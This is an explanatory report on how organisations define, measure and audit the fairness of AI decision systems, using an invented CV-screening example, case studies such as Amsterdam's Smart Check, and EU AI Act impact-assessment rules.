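# Assessing, auditing and certifying AI fairness processes

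## What is a fairness process, and who checks it?

A fairness process is the sequence of steps by which an organisation defines, measures, corrects and monitors the fairness of an AI system. Such systems help decide, for example, who gets a job interview, a loan or a hospital appointment. A system can be accurate on average and still repeatedly disadvantage one group. Researchers in machine learning, law and philosophy study this problem, known as algorithmic fairness, but have not agreed on a single definition of fairness, so each organisation has to choose one. That choice, like every other choice within the process, is a fairness decision, as distinct from a decision the model makes about an individual.

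People outside the development team have reasons to examine these choices. A company buying a hiring tool wants to know what it is getting, a regulator wants to know whether the tool breaks the law, and rejected applicants may want to know both. They can use several kinds of checks, which differ in who carries them out and what they can establish.

### The decisions, in order

A typical fairness process contains seven main decisions:

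1. what the system is for, and whether the organisation needs AI for that purpose at all;
2. which groups to compare, for example men and women, ethnic groups, or combinations of the two;
3. which metric to use, meaning the quantity that should be equal across those groups;
4. how large a gap to tolerate before calling the result unfair;
5. how to correct a gap that is too large;
6. what to monitor after launch, how often, and what should trigger a new review;
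7. who makes the six decisions above, and who can overrule them.

Even the most technical-looking of these involve judgement. Correction, for example, requires developers to choose between methods with different drawbacks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sorts these methods by the point at which developers intervene. They can alter the training data, which works with almost any model but may destroy legitimately useful patterns. They can build a fairness constraint into the training, which usually gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy but ties the method to one type of model. Or they can adjust the finished model's outputs, which avoids retraining but may make the predictions worse.

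*SAF* (Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness; Curto and Comim, 2023) presents one published model of the whole process. It starts from the premise that no single interpretation of fairness suits every machine learning system, and proposes that the people a system affects should agree on one for that system. The process has nine steps, numbered 0 to 8. In step 0, a multidisciplinary development team studies the legal and social setting, makes a preliminary impact assessment and identifies the stakeholders inside and outside the company, with special attention to groups vulnerable to discrimination. The stakeholders' representatives then agree on fairness objectives. They must also be free to conclude that the system is unnecessary, in which case the team should not build it.

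Steps 1 to 3 cover users' needs, the make-up of the team and the design, and stakeholders join the design sessions. In steps 4 to 6, the team checks the data for proxies (seemingly neutral variables that stand in for sex or ethnicity), applies methods to reduce bias, and tests each risk in isolation. In step 7, the team launches the system and publishes indicators of its effect on stakeholders. In step 8, the team monitors the system, and it repeats the process whenever it revises or retunes the model.

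Curto and Comim discuss purpose and who decides in detail, but say much less about the metric and the tolerated gap, which they leave largely to the stakeholders. They write that the outcome should at least satisfy demographic parity, which means equal rates of favourable results across groups, and "negative dominance", which would mean, for example, that Black applicants should not make up the majority of rejected applicants. This minimum fits poorly with their premise, since they list demographic parity among the "mechanical" interpretations of fairness that cannot claim to be universal.

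They had not tested the process empirically when they published it. They also said it lacked guidelines for assessing its impact and for evaluating compliance with it. They warned that without such evaluation, an organisation could use the process as cover for unethical or illegal conduct. They expected the process to make auditing, certification and accreditation easier, because a team that follows it can explain how it reached its fairness decisions.

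ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), a technical report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, also places identifying stakeholders and setting acceptance criteria at a project's inception, before design and development. It helps to settle the tolerated gap early because a team that picks it after seeing the results can always find one that its system meets.

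### What practitioners report

Many teams do much less than this. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages left out the word "fairness" to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Eleven of the 26 reported using no technique to promote fairness. Only three measured it with explicit fairness metrics. Twelve described little or no evaluation, and eleven used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, as a stand-in. One participant said, "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair".

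Ten participants also said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, while eleven kept some on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive. When asked who interprets the requirements, nine pointed to technical or domain experts and only four to managers. When fairness conflicted with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision, while four treated it as a core value.

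These figures don't show how common each practice is, because the sample is small, one participant could count under several headings, and some interviewees worked on matters such as remote sensing or wireless communication, where the system may not be choosing between people at all. The interviewers also had to explain the concept of fairness to participants who did not know it. A second table in the paper gives different counts: two instead of three for explicit metrics, eight instead of twelve for little or no evaluation, and sixteen instead of eleven for performance measures. Explicit measurement was rare by either count. An auditor who visits a team like these may find no metric to check and no written reason for not using one.

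### One tool, two versions

An invented example shows why the choice of metric matters. An employer uses a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for interview. Of the 600 men who apply, 300 (50%) are qualified for the job, and of the 400 women, 160 (40%) are qualified. Version A of the tool shortlists 180 men, 150 of them qualified, and 84 women, 72 of them qualified. The developers then correct the tool, and Version B shortlists 168 men, 142 of them qualified, and 98 women, 76 of them qualified.

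The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable result, such as a place on a shortlist. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Both appear in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements a city law against using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. For tools that score candidates without selecting them, the department uses a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

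The other two measures account for qualifications. The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified members whom the tool shortlists. Precision is the share of those shortlisted who are qualified.

| | Version A, men | Version A, women | Version B, men | Version B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 180 of 600 | 84 of 400 | 168 of 600 | 98 of 400 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% | 28% | 24.5% |
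| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 45% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Precision | 83% | 86% | 85% | 78% |

Version A fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and version B passes it. Auditors use significance tests to check separately whether a ratio could have arisen by chance. Version B also nearly eliminates the gap of five percentage points in true positive rates. But it lowers precision for women relative to men. Shortlisted women are slightly more likely than shortlisted men to be qualified under version A, and clearly less likely under version B.

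Version B adds four qualified women to the shortlist and removes eight qualified men. It also adds ten unqualified women and removes four unqualified men. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the employer is trying to achieve and what it owes each applicant.

Some other measures would have missed the problem in version A. It classifies 70% of the men and 75% of the women correctly, so a team that used accuracy as its stand-in for fairness might conclude that the tool favours women. The negative dominance test, at least as Curto and Comim illustrate it, would also miss the problem, because it checks whether women are a majority of the rejected applicants. They make up 316 of the 736 applicants whom version A rejects, or 43%, largely because fewer women applied.

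### Why the measures conflict

The gap in precision widens under version B because of an arithmetic constraint that applies to any such tool. The qualified people on the shortlist, as a share of all applicants in their group, can be calculated in two ways, so selection rate × precision = share qualified × true positive rate. For men under version A, both sides equal 0.25 (0.30 × 0.833 and 0.50 × 0.50). The share qualified is 0.50 among men and 0.40 among women, so if both groups had the same selection rate and the same precision, their true positive rates would have to differ. When the share qualified differs between groups, a tool can equalise at most two of selection rate, precision and true positive rate, unless it shortlists no qualified person at all. A better-known, related result concerns equalised odds, a stricter standard that requires groups to have equal true positive rates and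 equal false positive rates (the share of unqualified people whom the tool wrongly shortlists). As Ferrara recounts, Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova proved that when groups differ in their share of qualified people, no system can satisfy equalised odds and also make equally reliable predictions for each group, except in highly restrictive cases such as perfect prediction. Version B comes close to equalised odds, with false positive rates of 8.7% for men and 9.2% for women, so its precision has to differ between the groups.

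An organisation therefore has to justify its choice of measure by how it uses the system. An employer that wants qualified women and qualified men to have the same chance of an interview has reason to compare true positive rates, while one that worries that interviewers will lose confidence in the women on the list has reason to monitor precision. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for the UK public sector, advises teams to weigh the practical consequences of each metric in its context, check that their choice is lawful, and publish it with its rationale in plain language.

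The measures also differ in the data they need. Selection rates require only the applicants' groups and the tool's results, though Leslie and colleagues point out that information on protected characteristics is often missing or unreliable. True positive rates and precision also require someone to judge whether each applicant is qualified, including those the tool rejected. The invented example provides that information, but a real employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. If the employer defines "qualified" by its own past hiring, it may build old prejudice into the standard.

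### Who checks, against what, and with what result

People use the names of the various checks loosely, and often interchangeably. Three facts are enough to tell them apart.

| Check | Who does it | Against what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system, ideally with the people affected | The system's likely or actual effects on people; often no pass mark | An account of the effects and of ways to reduce harm |
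| Compliance evaluation | The organisation itself, a customer or an outside body | Stated requirements, with evidence and criteria fixed in advance | A finding, for each requirement, of whether the organisation meets it |
| Audit | An internal auditor, a business partner or an independent auditor | Criteria set before the audit begins | Documented findings |
| Certification | An independent certification body | A standard | A written statement that a product, management system or person meets the standard |
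| Accreditation | An authoritative accreditation body | Requirements for competence and impartiality | Formal recognition of a certification body or laboratory |

An impact assessment of the CV-screening tool would follow what happens to the 1,000 applicants under each version, and perhaps what would happen to them without the tool. An assessor can also use the same method to assess what difference the fairness process made to people.

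Compliance evaluation is narrower because it checks whether a system meets the employer's policy, without judging whether the policy is the right one. If the policy sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, version A fails and version B passes. If the policy instead limits the gap in precision to five percentage points, version A passes with a gap of about two points, and version B fails with a gap of about seven.

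This limitation is the reason for distinguishing outcome audits from process audits. In an outcome audit, the auditor tests how a system's results differ between groups. New York's bias audit is an example, since the city asks for selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. In a process audit, the auditor tests whether the organisation properly made, justified and carried out its fairness decisions, including the decision to use an impact ratio, so the hiring tool could pass either audit and fail the other.

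Much of the formal vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard that defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The term covers activities such as testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. An audit in this sense needs requirements that somebody has already defined. The standard does not define "compliance", so readers should check what an author means by "compliance evaluation".

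The same standard classifies checks by who performs them. A first-party check is one that an organisation carries out on itself, even if it pays a consultant to do the work under its control. A second party has a user's interest in what is being checked, like an employer that examines a vendor's hiring tool before buying it. The standard's own examples include consumer groups and some regulators. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in what is being checked.

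The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection disqualifies auditors who took part in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also disqualifies those who, during the audit, have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. EU law calls the vendor the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the employer the deployer, which uses it. A provider may have chosen the metric years before a deployer chose the cut-off score, so an auditor who talks to only one of them will miss some of the fairness decisions.

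Certification is by definition done by a third party. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure initiative, repeats the ISO/IEC definition: third-party attestation about an object of conformity assessment, with the exception of accreditation. In accreditation, a separate body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*, a notice from the American National Standards Institute, cites the accreditation body ANAB, which accredits laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 and offers product certifiers accreditation to other standards, including ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation does not assess the CV-screening tool itself, so a vendor that advertises its tool as "accredited" is misusing the term.

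## How can one tell whether a fairness process changed anything?

The developers of the CV-screening tool raised its impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.875, but the employer still does not know what its fairness process achieved. If an assessor treats the process as an intervention, its effect is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the assessor has to find a credible substitute for it.

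Before anyone sees results, the team writes down the effect it expects, for whom, how large and by when. For the hiring tool, it might predict that women's selection rate will reach at least 85% of men's within a year and that the shortlist will lose no more than 2% of its qualified people. Version B meets both conditions on the invented figures, losing 4 of 222 qualified people (1.8%).

The corrected tool also needs to be compared with whatever applicants faced before it. Developers naturally compare version B with version A, but if they corrected the tool before launch, applicants never dealt with version A, only with recruiters who read CVs by hand. If those recruiters shortlisted women at 95% of the men's rate, and version B's ratio is lower, women are worse off than before the employer bought the tool, even though the process improved it.

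### Following the same applicants to the job

The easiest comparison is to run both versions on the same 1,000 applications, so that differences in who applied cannot explain differences in the results. Version B shortlists 14 more women and 12 fewer men, but only the individual records show who was added or removed. The net gain of 14 women could come from 14 additions, or from 30 additions and 16 removals. In the second case, the correction reshuffled the list in ways that perhaps nobody intended.

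This comparison cannot show what people do with the tool's output. For example, recruiters might hire one in four of the shortlisted men but only one in seven of the shortlisted women.

| | Version A, men | Version A, women | Version B, men | Version B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 180 | 84 | 168 | 98 |
| Hired | 45 | 12 | 42 | 14 |
| Hiring rate | 7.5% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
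| Hiring ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The shortlist now passes the four-fifths rule, but women are half as likely as men to get a job. The correction led to two more women and three fewer men being hired. Most of the remaining gap arises at the recruiters' stage and cannot be fixed by adjusting the tool.

Even the rise from 0.40 to 0.50 depends on recruiters treating the new list as they treated the old one. The women on version B's list are less often qualified. If recruiters hire only qualified people, and hire the same share of them as under version A, about 13 women get jobs and the ratio is about 0.45. Finding the true ratio requires data on what recruiters do.

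A Spanish case shows the opposite pattern, with a gap in the shortlists that does not appear in the hiring figures. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But analysts shortlisted 9.00% of the women matched to full-time jobs and 11.87% of the men, a ratio of 0.758. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio was 0.786. The hiring figure is less reliable than the shortlisting figures because the agency does not systematically collect data on what employers do after receiving a shortlist.

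### Before and after

Many organisations can only compare results before and after a change, which can be badly misleading, as the Barcelona data show. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, yet Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of any deliberate intervention. If the agency had started a fairness process in 2018, it could have credited that process with the whole improvement.

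The gap narrowed partly because shortlisting rates for both sexes fell from roughly 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would halve the gap to about 3.3 points even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same. More applicants per vacancy may explain the lower rates, but the aggregated data cannot show why the gap shrank further. An assessor who has only this kind of comparison should at least measure the gap over several periods before the process begins, to see whether it was already closing, and report the ratio of the two rates alongside the gap.

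### Randomised trials

A randomised trial deals with this problem. The employer assigns vacancies at random to version A or version B and follows applicants through to hiring. Random assignment makes the two sets of vacancies alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. Recruiters also respond to real lists. Randomising vacancies is better than randomising individual applicants, because applicants for the same job compete with each other.

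The main obstacle to a trial is the number of applicants it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in women's hiring rate from 3.0% to 3.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 20,000 women under each version. Detecting a rise in the rate at which women are shortlisted from 21% to 24.5% takes about 2,250 under each. Randomising whole vacancies raises both numbers. Most employers could therefore test the effect on shortlists, but their estimates of the effect on hiring would be less precise.

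A trial also raises an ethical problem, because an employer that already believes version A disadvantages women would knowingly use it on half of its vacancies. A trial is easier to defend when the team is unsure which version is better, or when it cannot introduce the new version everywhere at once.

### A staggered rollout, and fairness that drifts

When an organisation introduces a change in some places before others, evaluators can use the places still waiting to estimate what would have happened without it. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) uses such a rollout in Cook County, Illinois. The county's assessor estimates the value of each home, which determines the owner's property tax. The office had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Until 2018 it used simple statistical models for each township, plus undocumented manual adjustments. It then introduced a machine-learning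 model with richer location data, first in Chicago in 2021, then in the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

For each home sold, Liu divided the assessed value by the sale price and estimated how this ratio varied with price. A slope of zero means that the office assesses cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their value. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, so a home costing 1% more had a ratio about 0.43% lower. Using 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, Liu then compared the change in Chicago's slope with the change in suburbs that did not yet have the new model. This difference-in-differences design assumes that, without the reform, the slopes in Chicago and the suburbs would have changed by the same amount.

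The new model raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the unfairness. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by 19.4%, or about $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. That would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year in tax if the whole adjustment went to that home. Appeals did not undo the gain, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions. Liu found the same effect of 0.216 on the values used for tax bills.

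The same model had no detectable effect on the slope in either suburban area. The northern suburbs had little to fix, because their average error was already 17.1%, against 40.0% in Chicago before the reform. In 2017 the southern suburbs were about as unfair as Chicago, with a slope of −0.46. Over the next five years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The county fixes its assessments for three years at a time, so the rising prices corrected some of the overvaluation of cheap homes, and the slope moved to −0.38 before the office reassessed anything. The boom stalled in 2023, and the new model, which was trained on prices from the boom, set values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest.

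Fairness drift is a change in a deployed system's fairness caused by changes in its surroundings. As Liu recounts, Davis and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after following clinical models for eleven years. They found that updating a model could restore fairness or widen disparities. In Cook County, an assessor who studied only Chicago would have judged the new model a success, while one who studied only the southern suburbs would have found no benefit.

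The study covers only three areas, so its statistical tests are weak. The Chicago result has a p-value of 0.03 in the analysis that also accounts for neighbourhoods' racial composition, and 0.08 in the one that does not. The new assessor who took office in 2018 also changed staff, data and review procedures. Liu responds that two reassessments under the same administration, before the new model, moved the slope by at most about 0.05. In 2021 the office also applied an adjustment that flattens the slope by design. It dropped this adjustment for Chicago's 2024 reassessment, and about 70% of the improvement remained. The evidence that the reform worked in Chicago is therefore good, but there is less evidence about which part of the reform caused the improvement.

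The applicants and vacancies that a hiring tool handles also change, so an assessor should repeat the measurements on fixed dates, after changes to the tool, and when the applicant pool shifts noticeably. Running the old version of the tool on the new applicants each time helps separate the effect of the correction from the effect of any change in the pool.

### Delayed impact

In *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues proposed that organisations record a system's behaviour over time, because a fairness measure may itself change how the system affects people. They cited *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), in which Lydia Liu, Dean and colleagues showed mathematically how a fairness rule can harm the group it is meant to protect.

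A rule that equalises loan approval rates, for example, may lead a bank to lend to more people in a disadvantaged group, including some who are unlikely to repay. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The extra loans raise the group's average score only if more than two thirds of the new borrowers repay. If fewer do, the average score falls and later loans become harder to get, even though the gap in approvals has closed.

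A mathematical model of this kind shows that such harm is possible. How often it happens depends on repayment rates and on how much a default harms the borrower, which vary by lender. Liu cites later work by D'Amour and colleagues (2020) for the same conclusion, and by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) for the finding that predictions can change the population on which they are later evaluated. The Cook County results add field evidence that fairness changes after deployment, though the housing market caused the change there, not the model's decisions.

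For the hiring tool, the delayed effects would appear among the people version B adds to the list. Ten of the additional women are unqualified. If interviewers repeatedly meet weak candidates among the women, they may start to discount the others, and next year's hiring data will reflect it. The assessor would need to follow interview results and job retention for a year or more to see whether this happens.

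### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few organisations have tested a fairness process as thoroughly as the city of Amsterdam. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a system meant to screen welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. A companion piece, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, sets out the methods and figures.

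The city stated its expected effects in advance. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them finding real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

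The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, a baseline that organisations rarely establish. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants. After finding bias against migrants, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had merited investigation, for example, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. The direction of the bias changed from stage to stage:

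| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in testing | Men, by 14%; non-Dutch nationals, by 30%; people with non-Western nationalities, almost twice as often |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Men, still; almost no gap by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Women, by 22%; Dutch nationals |

Reweighting had side effects even in testing. Lighthouse Reports found that, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had raised the related objection that equal results by migration background do not guarantee equal results for, say, migrant women.

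The correction may have overshot, but the applicants as well as the model changed between the original model's test and the live pilot, so the change in applicants could also explain the result. Scoring the pilot's applications with the original model as well would have helped to separate the two effects. The pilot was also small, with nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, this would happen about one time in thirty.

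Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. A summary of the city's final evaluation on the research-sharing site openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account is definitive, because Lighthouse worked from the city's aggregate counts and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

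The design of the pilot may explain part of the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, while Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes employees checking the applications the model had flagged. Such checks can reveal wrongful flags, but not whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own. The city could have made that comparison by asking caseworkers to screen a random sample of applications without seeing the model's label.

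In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The fairness process had changed the model's test results, but those results did not hold in live use, and the city abandoned the system because of evidence the process produced. Applicants went back to being screened by caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis. Compared with that earlier screening, the process may have had almost no lasting effect on applicants.

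### Who bears the cost

The pilot had consequences for the people it assessed. When investigating an application, Amsterdam's investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit homes unannounced, and payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The project cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

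Testing on past cases avoids most of the harm to applicants but doesn't show how the system will perform in live use. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has occurred. A responsible pilot therefore limits how many people it exposes and sets in advance what result will end it. Amsterdam had no stopping rule, so when its project manager wanted about another 12 months of testing, the decision fell to a politician.

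The harm also depends on what selection means for the person selected. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, asks what impact selection has, whether people can object effectively, and whether the system targets groups that are already marginalised. Gaps of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, because being shortlisted is an opportunity and being flagged for fraud is a burden. An assessment that reports only the gap will miss this.

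A gap can also shrink entirely because the better-off group does worse. Suppose the hiring tool still shortlisted 84 women, as under version A, but cut the number of men from 180 to 144. The selection rates would be 21% for women and 24% for men, and the impact ratio would be 0.875, the same as under version B, although no more women would be shortlisted than under version A. Version B does help women, but more than half of the narrowing in the gap between true positive rates comes from a fall in the men's rate.

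Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when people compete for a fixed number of places. It is harder to defend when one person can be treated better without another being treated worse. For example, an agency could equalise wrongful fraud investigations between groups by needlessly investigating more people from the group it had treated better. Assessors should therefore report each group's results before and after the process, not only the gap between groups. Tommasi and colleagues suggested that organisations declare the greatest loss of accuracy they will accept for fairness, with particular attention to groups the law does not specifically protect.

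### Whether participation altered a decision

Curto and Comim want stakeholders to be free to conclude that a system is unnecessary. To tell whether an organisation honoured that freedom, an assessor needs a dated record of what the team intended before the consultation, what participants asked for and what the team then did. Minutes and attendance lists are not enough to establish this.

In late 2021, Amsterdam city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the developers to use fewer variables and remove age. An assessor could measure the effect of removing age by running the model with and without it on the same applications.

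The Participation Council's main advice had no such effect. In March 2022 it told the city to discontinue the project, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with testing and then the live pilot. According to openresearch.amsterdam, participation played a crucial role, and the city council's later concerns matched those of the Participation Council. But the alderman stopped the project about 20 months after the advice, citing the risk of bias that the pilot had left unresolved. The timing suggests that participation changed the model's inputs, but that the pilot's results ended the project.

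The project manager told Pulitzer Center that the whole council was never going to support Smart Check. An assessor can check for this kind of expectation by asking the organisation, before it consults anyone, what participants would have to say for it to abandon the project. If it has no answer, participants can influence how the system works but probably not whether it goes ahead.

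## What do the rules on impact assessment ask about fairness?

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients and piloted Smart Check before any AI law required it to. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require cities in its position to write an impact assessment before they first use such a system. Canada already requires its federal departments to write one. ISO/IEC and the Council of Europe publish voluntary methods, and Colorado enacted a requirement but repealed it before anyone had to comply. Under all of these, an organisation describes the harm its system might do, but none requires it to state which fairness metric it chose and how large a gap it accepts.

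### Who has to assess under EU law

The AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, policing and public benefits. Article 27 requires some deployers of these systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how their use of the system may affect rights such as privacy, education and non-discrimination. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the amended article, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the high-risk systems they use in the sensitive areas listed in the Act, except critical infrastructure. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance.

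A private employer that buys the CV-screening tool therefore doesn't have to carry out this assessment, even though recruitment is a high-risk area, but a public hospital that buys the same tool does. In both cases the tool's provider must consider risks to fundamental rights as part of its risk management, but it doesn't know who will apply to a particular employer or what cut-off score that employer will set.

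Providers can also take a system out of the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence decisions. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who build and use such systems for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and found that people working with the same system sometimes disagreed about its category. The provider of a CV-screening tool would struggle to use this exemption, because a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk under the Act.

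### What the deployer has to write

Article 27 lists six things the deployer must describe. Some relate to the decisions in a fairness process, but a deployer can describe all six without explaining those decisions.

| The deployer must describe | Fairness decision involved | What the deployer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Purpose | Whether it needs AI for that purpose |
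| How long and how often it will use the system | None directly | When it will measure fairness again |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Groups to compare | Which groups it compares, and why |
| The specific risks of harm to those people | Metric and tolerated gap, at most indirectly | The metric and the gap |
| How it carries out human oversight | None directly | Whether the overseers treat groups equally |
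| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Correction, and who decides | The result that triggers action |

The public hospital could write that the tool may shortlist women less often than men, that recruiters review every list and that applicants can complain to the personnel department. That answer would be true of both version A, with an impact ratio of 0.70, and version B, with 0.875, so a reader could not tell which version the hospital uses or whether it has measured anything.

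The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one by the provider. It must update the assessment when it considers that one of the six descriptions is out of date. This leaves a gap when fairness changes even though the system has not, as happened in Cook County's southern suburbs, because a deployer that never measures fairness has no reason to think its description of the risks is out of date.

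### The questionnaire and the new dates

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, has to supply a questionnaire for these assessments. So far it has published only a draft, on 16 November 2026, and it will take comments until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It also invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once it appears. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for a public consultation, among other things.

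The draft has guiding questions for the deployer under each of the six headings of Article 27. The final version could therefore include questions about the metric and the tolerated gap under the heading on risks, without any change to the law.

Deployers also have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the CV-screening tool. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Members of the European Parliament backed the change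 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Opponents included the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, whose *AI Omnibus* objects that lawmakers made substantial changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. It also predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The transitional rules give them a reason to do so. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system without a fundamental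 rights assessment as long as the system's design stayed the same.

### Reusing a data protection assessment

Many deployers will already have written a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The European Commission's *Article 27* preserves the original wording, under which the new assessment "shall complement" the older one. Where sections of the older document already meet one of Article 27's obligations, the 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to those sections or copy them into the new assessment.

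This could improve some assessments. In a data protection assessment, an organisation must judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned. Article 27 itself contains neither requirement. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint on participatory assessments, notes that the Act's only suggestion to involve stakeholders is in a recital, which is part of the explanatory preamble and creates no duty.

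But a document about data processing may contain little about unequal results. The hospital's data protection assessment might cover how it stores CVs, who can read them and when it deletes them, without comparing men with women. Copying it would save time but would not show whether the tool is fair. The same amending law widens the right to use sensitive data for bias testing, but does not require deployers to run the tests.

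### What organisations did before the duty applied

FRA published its findings on 4 December 2025. They are based on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 and covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

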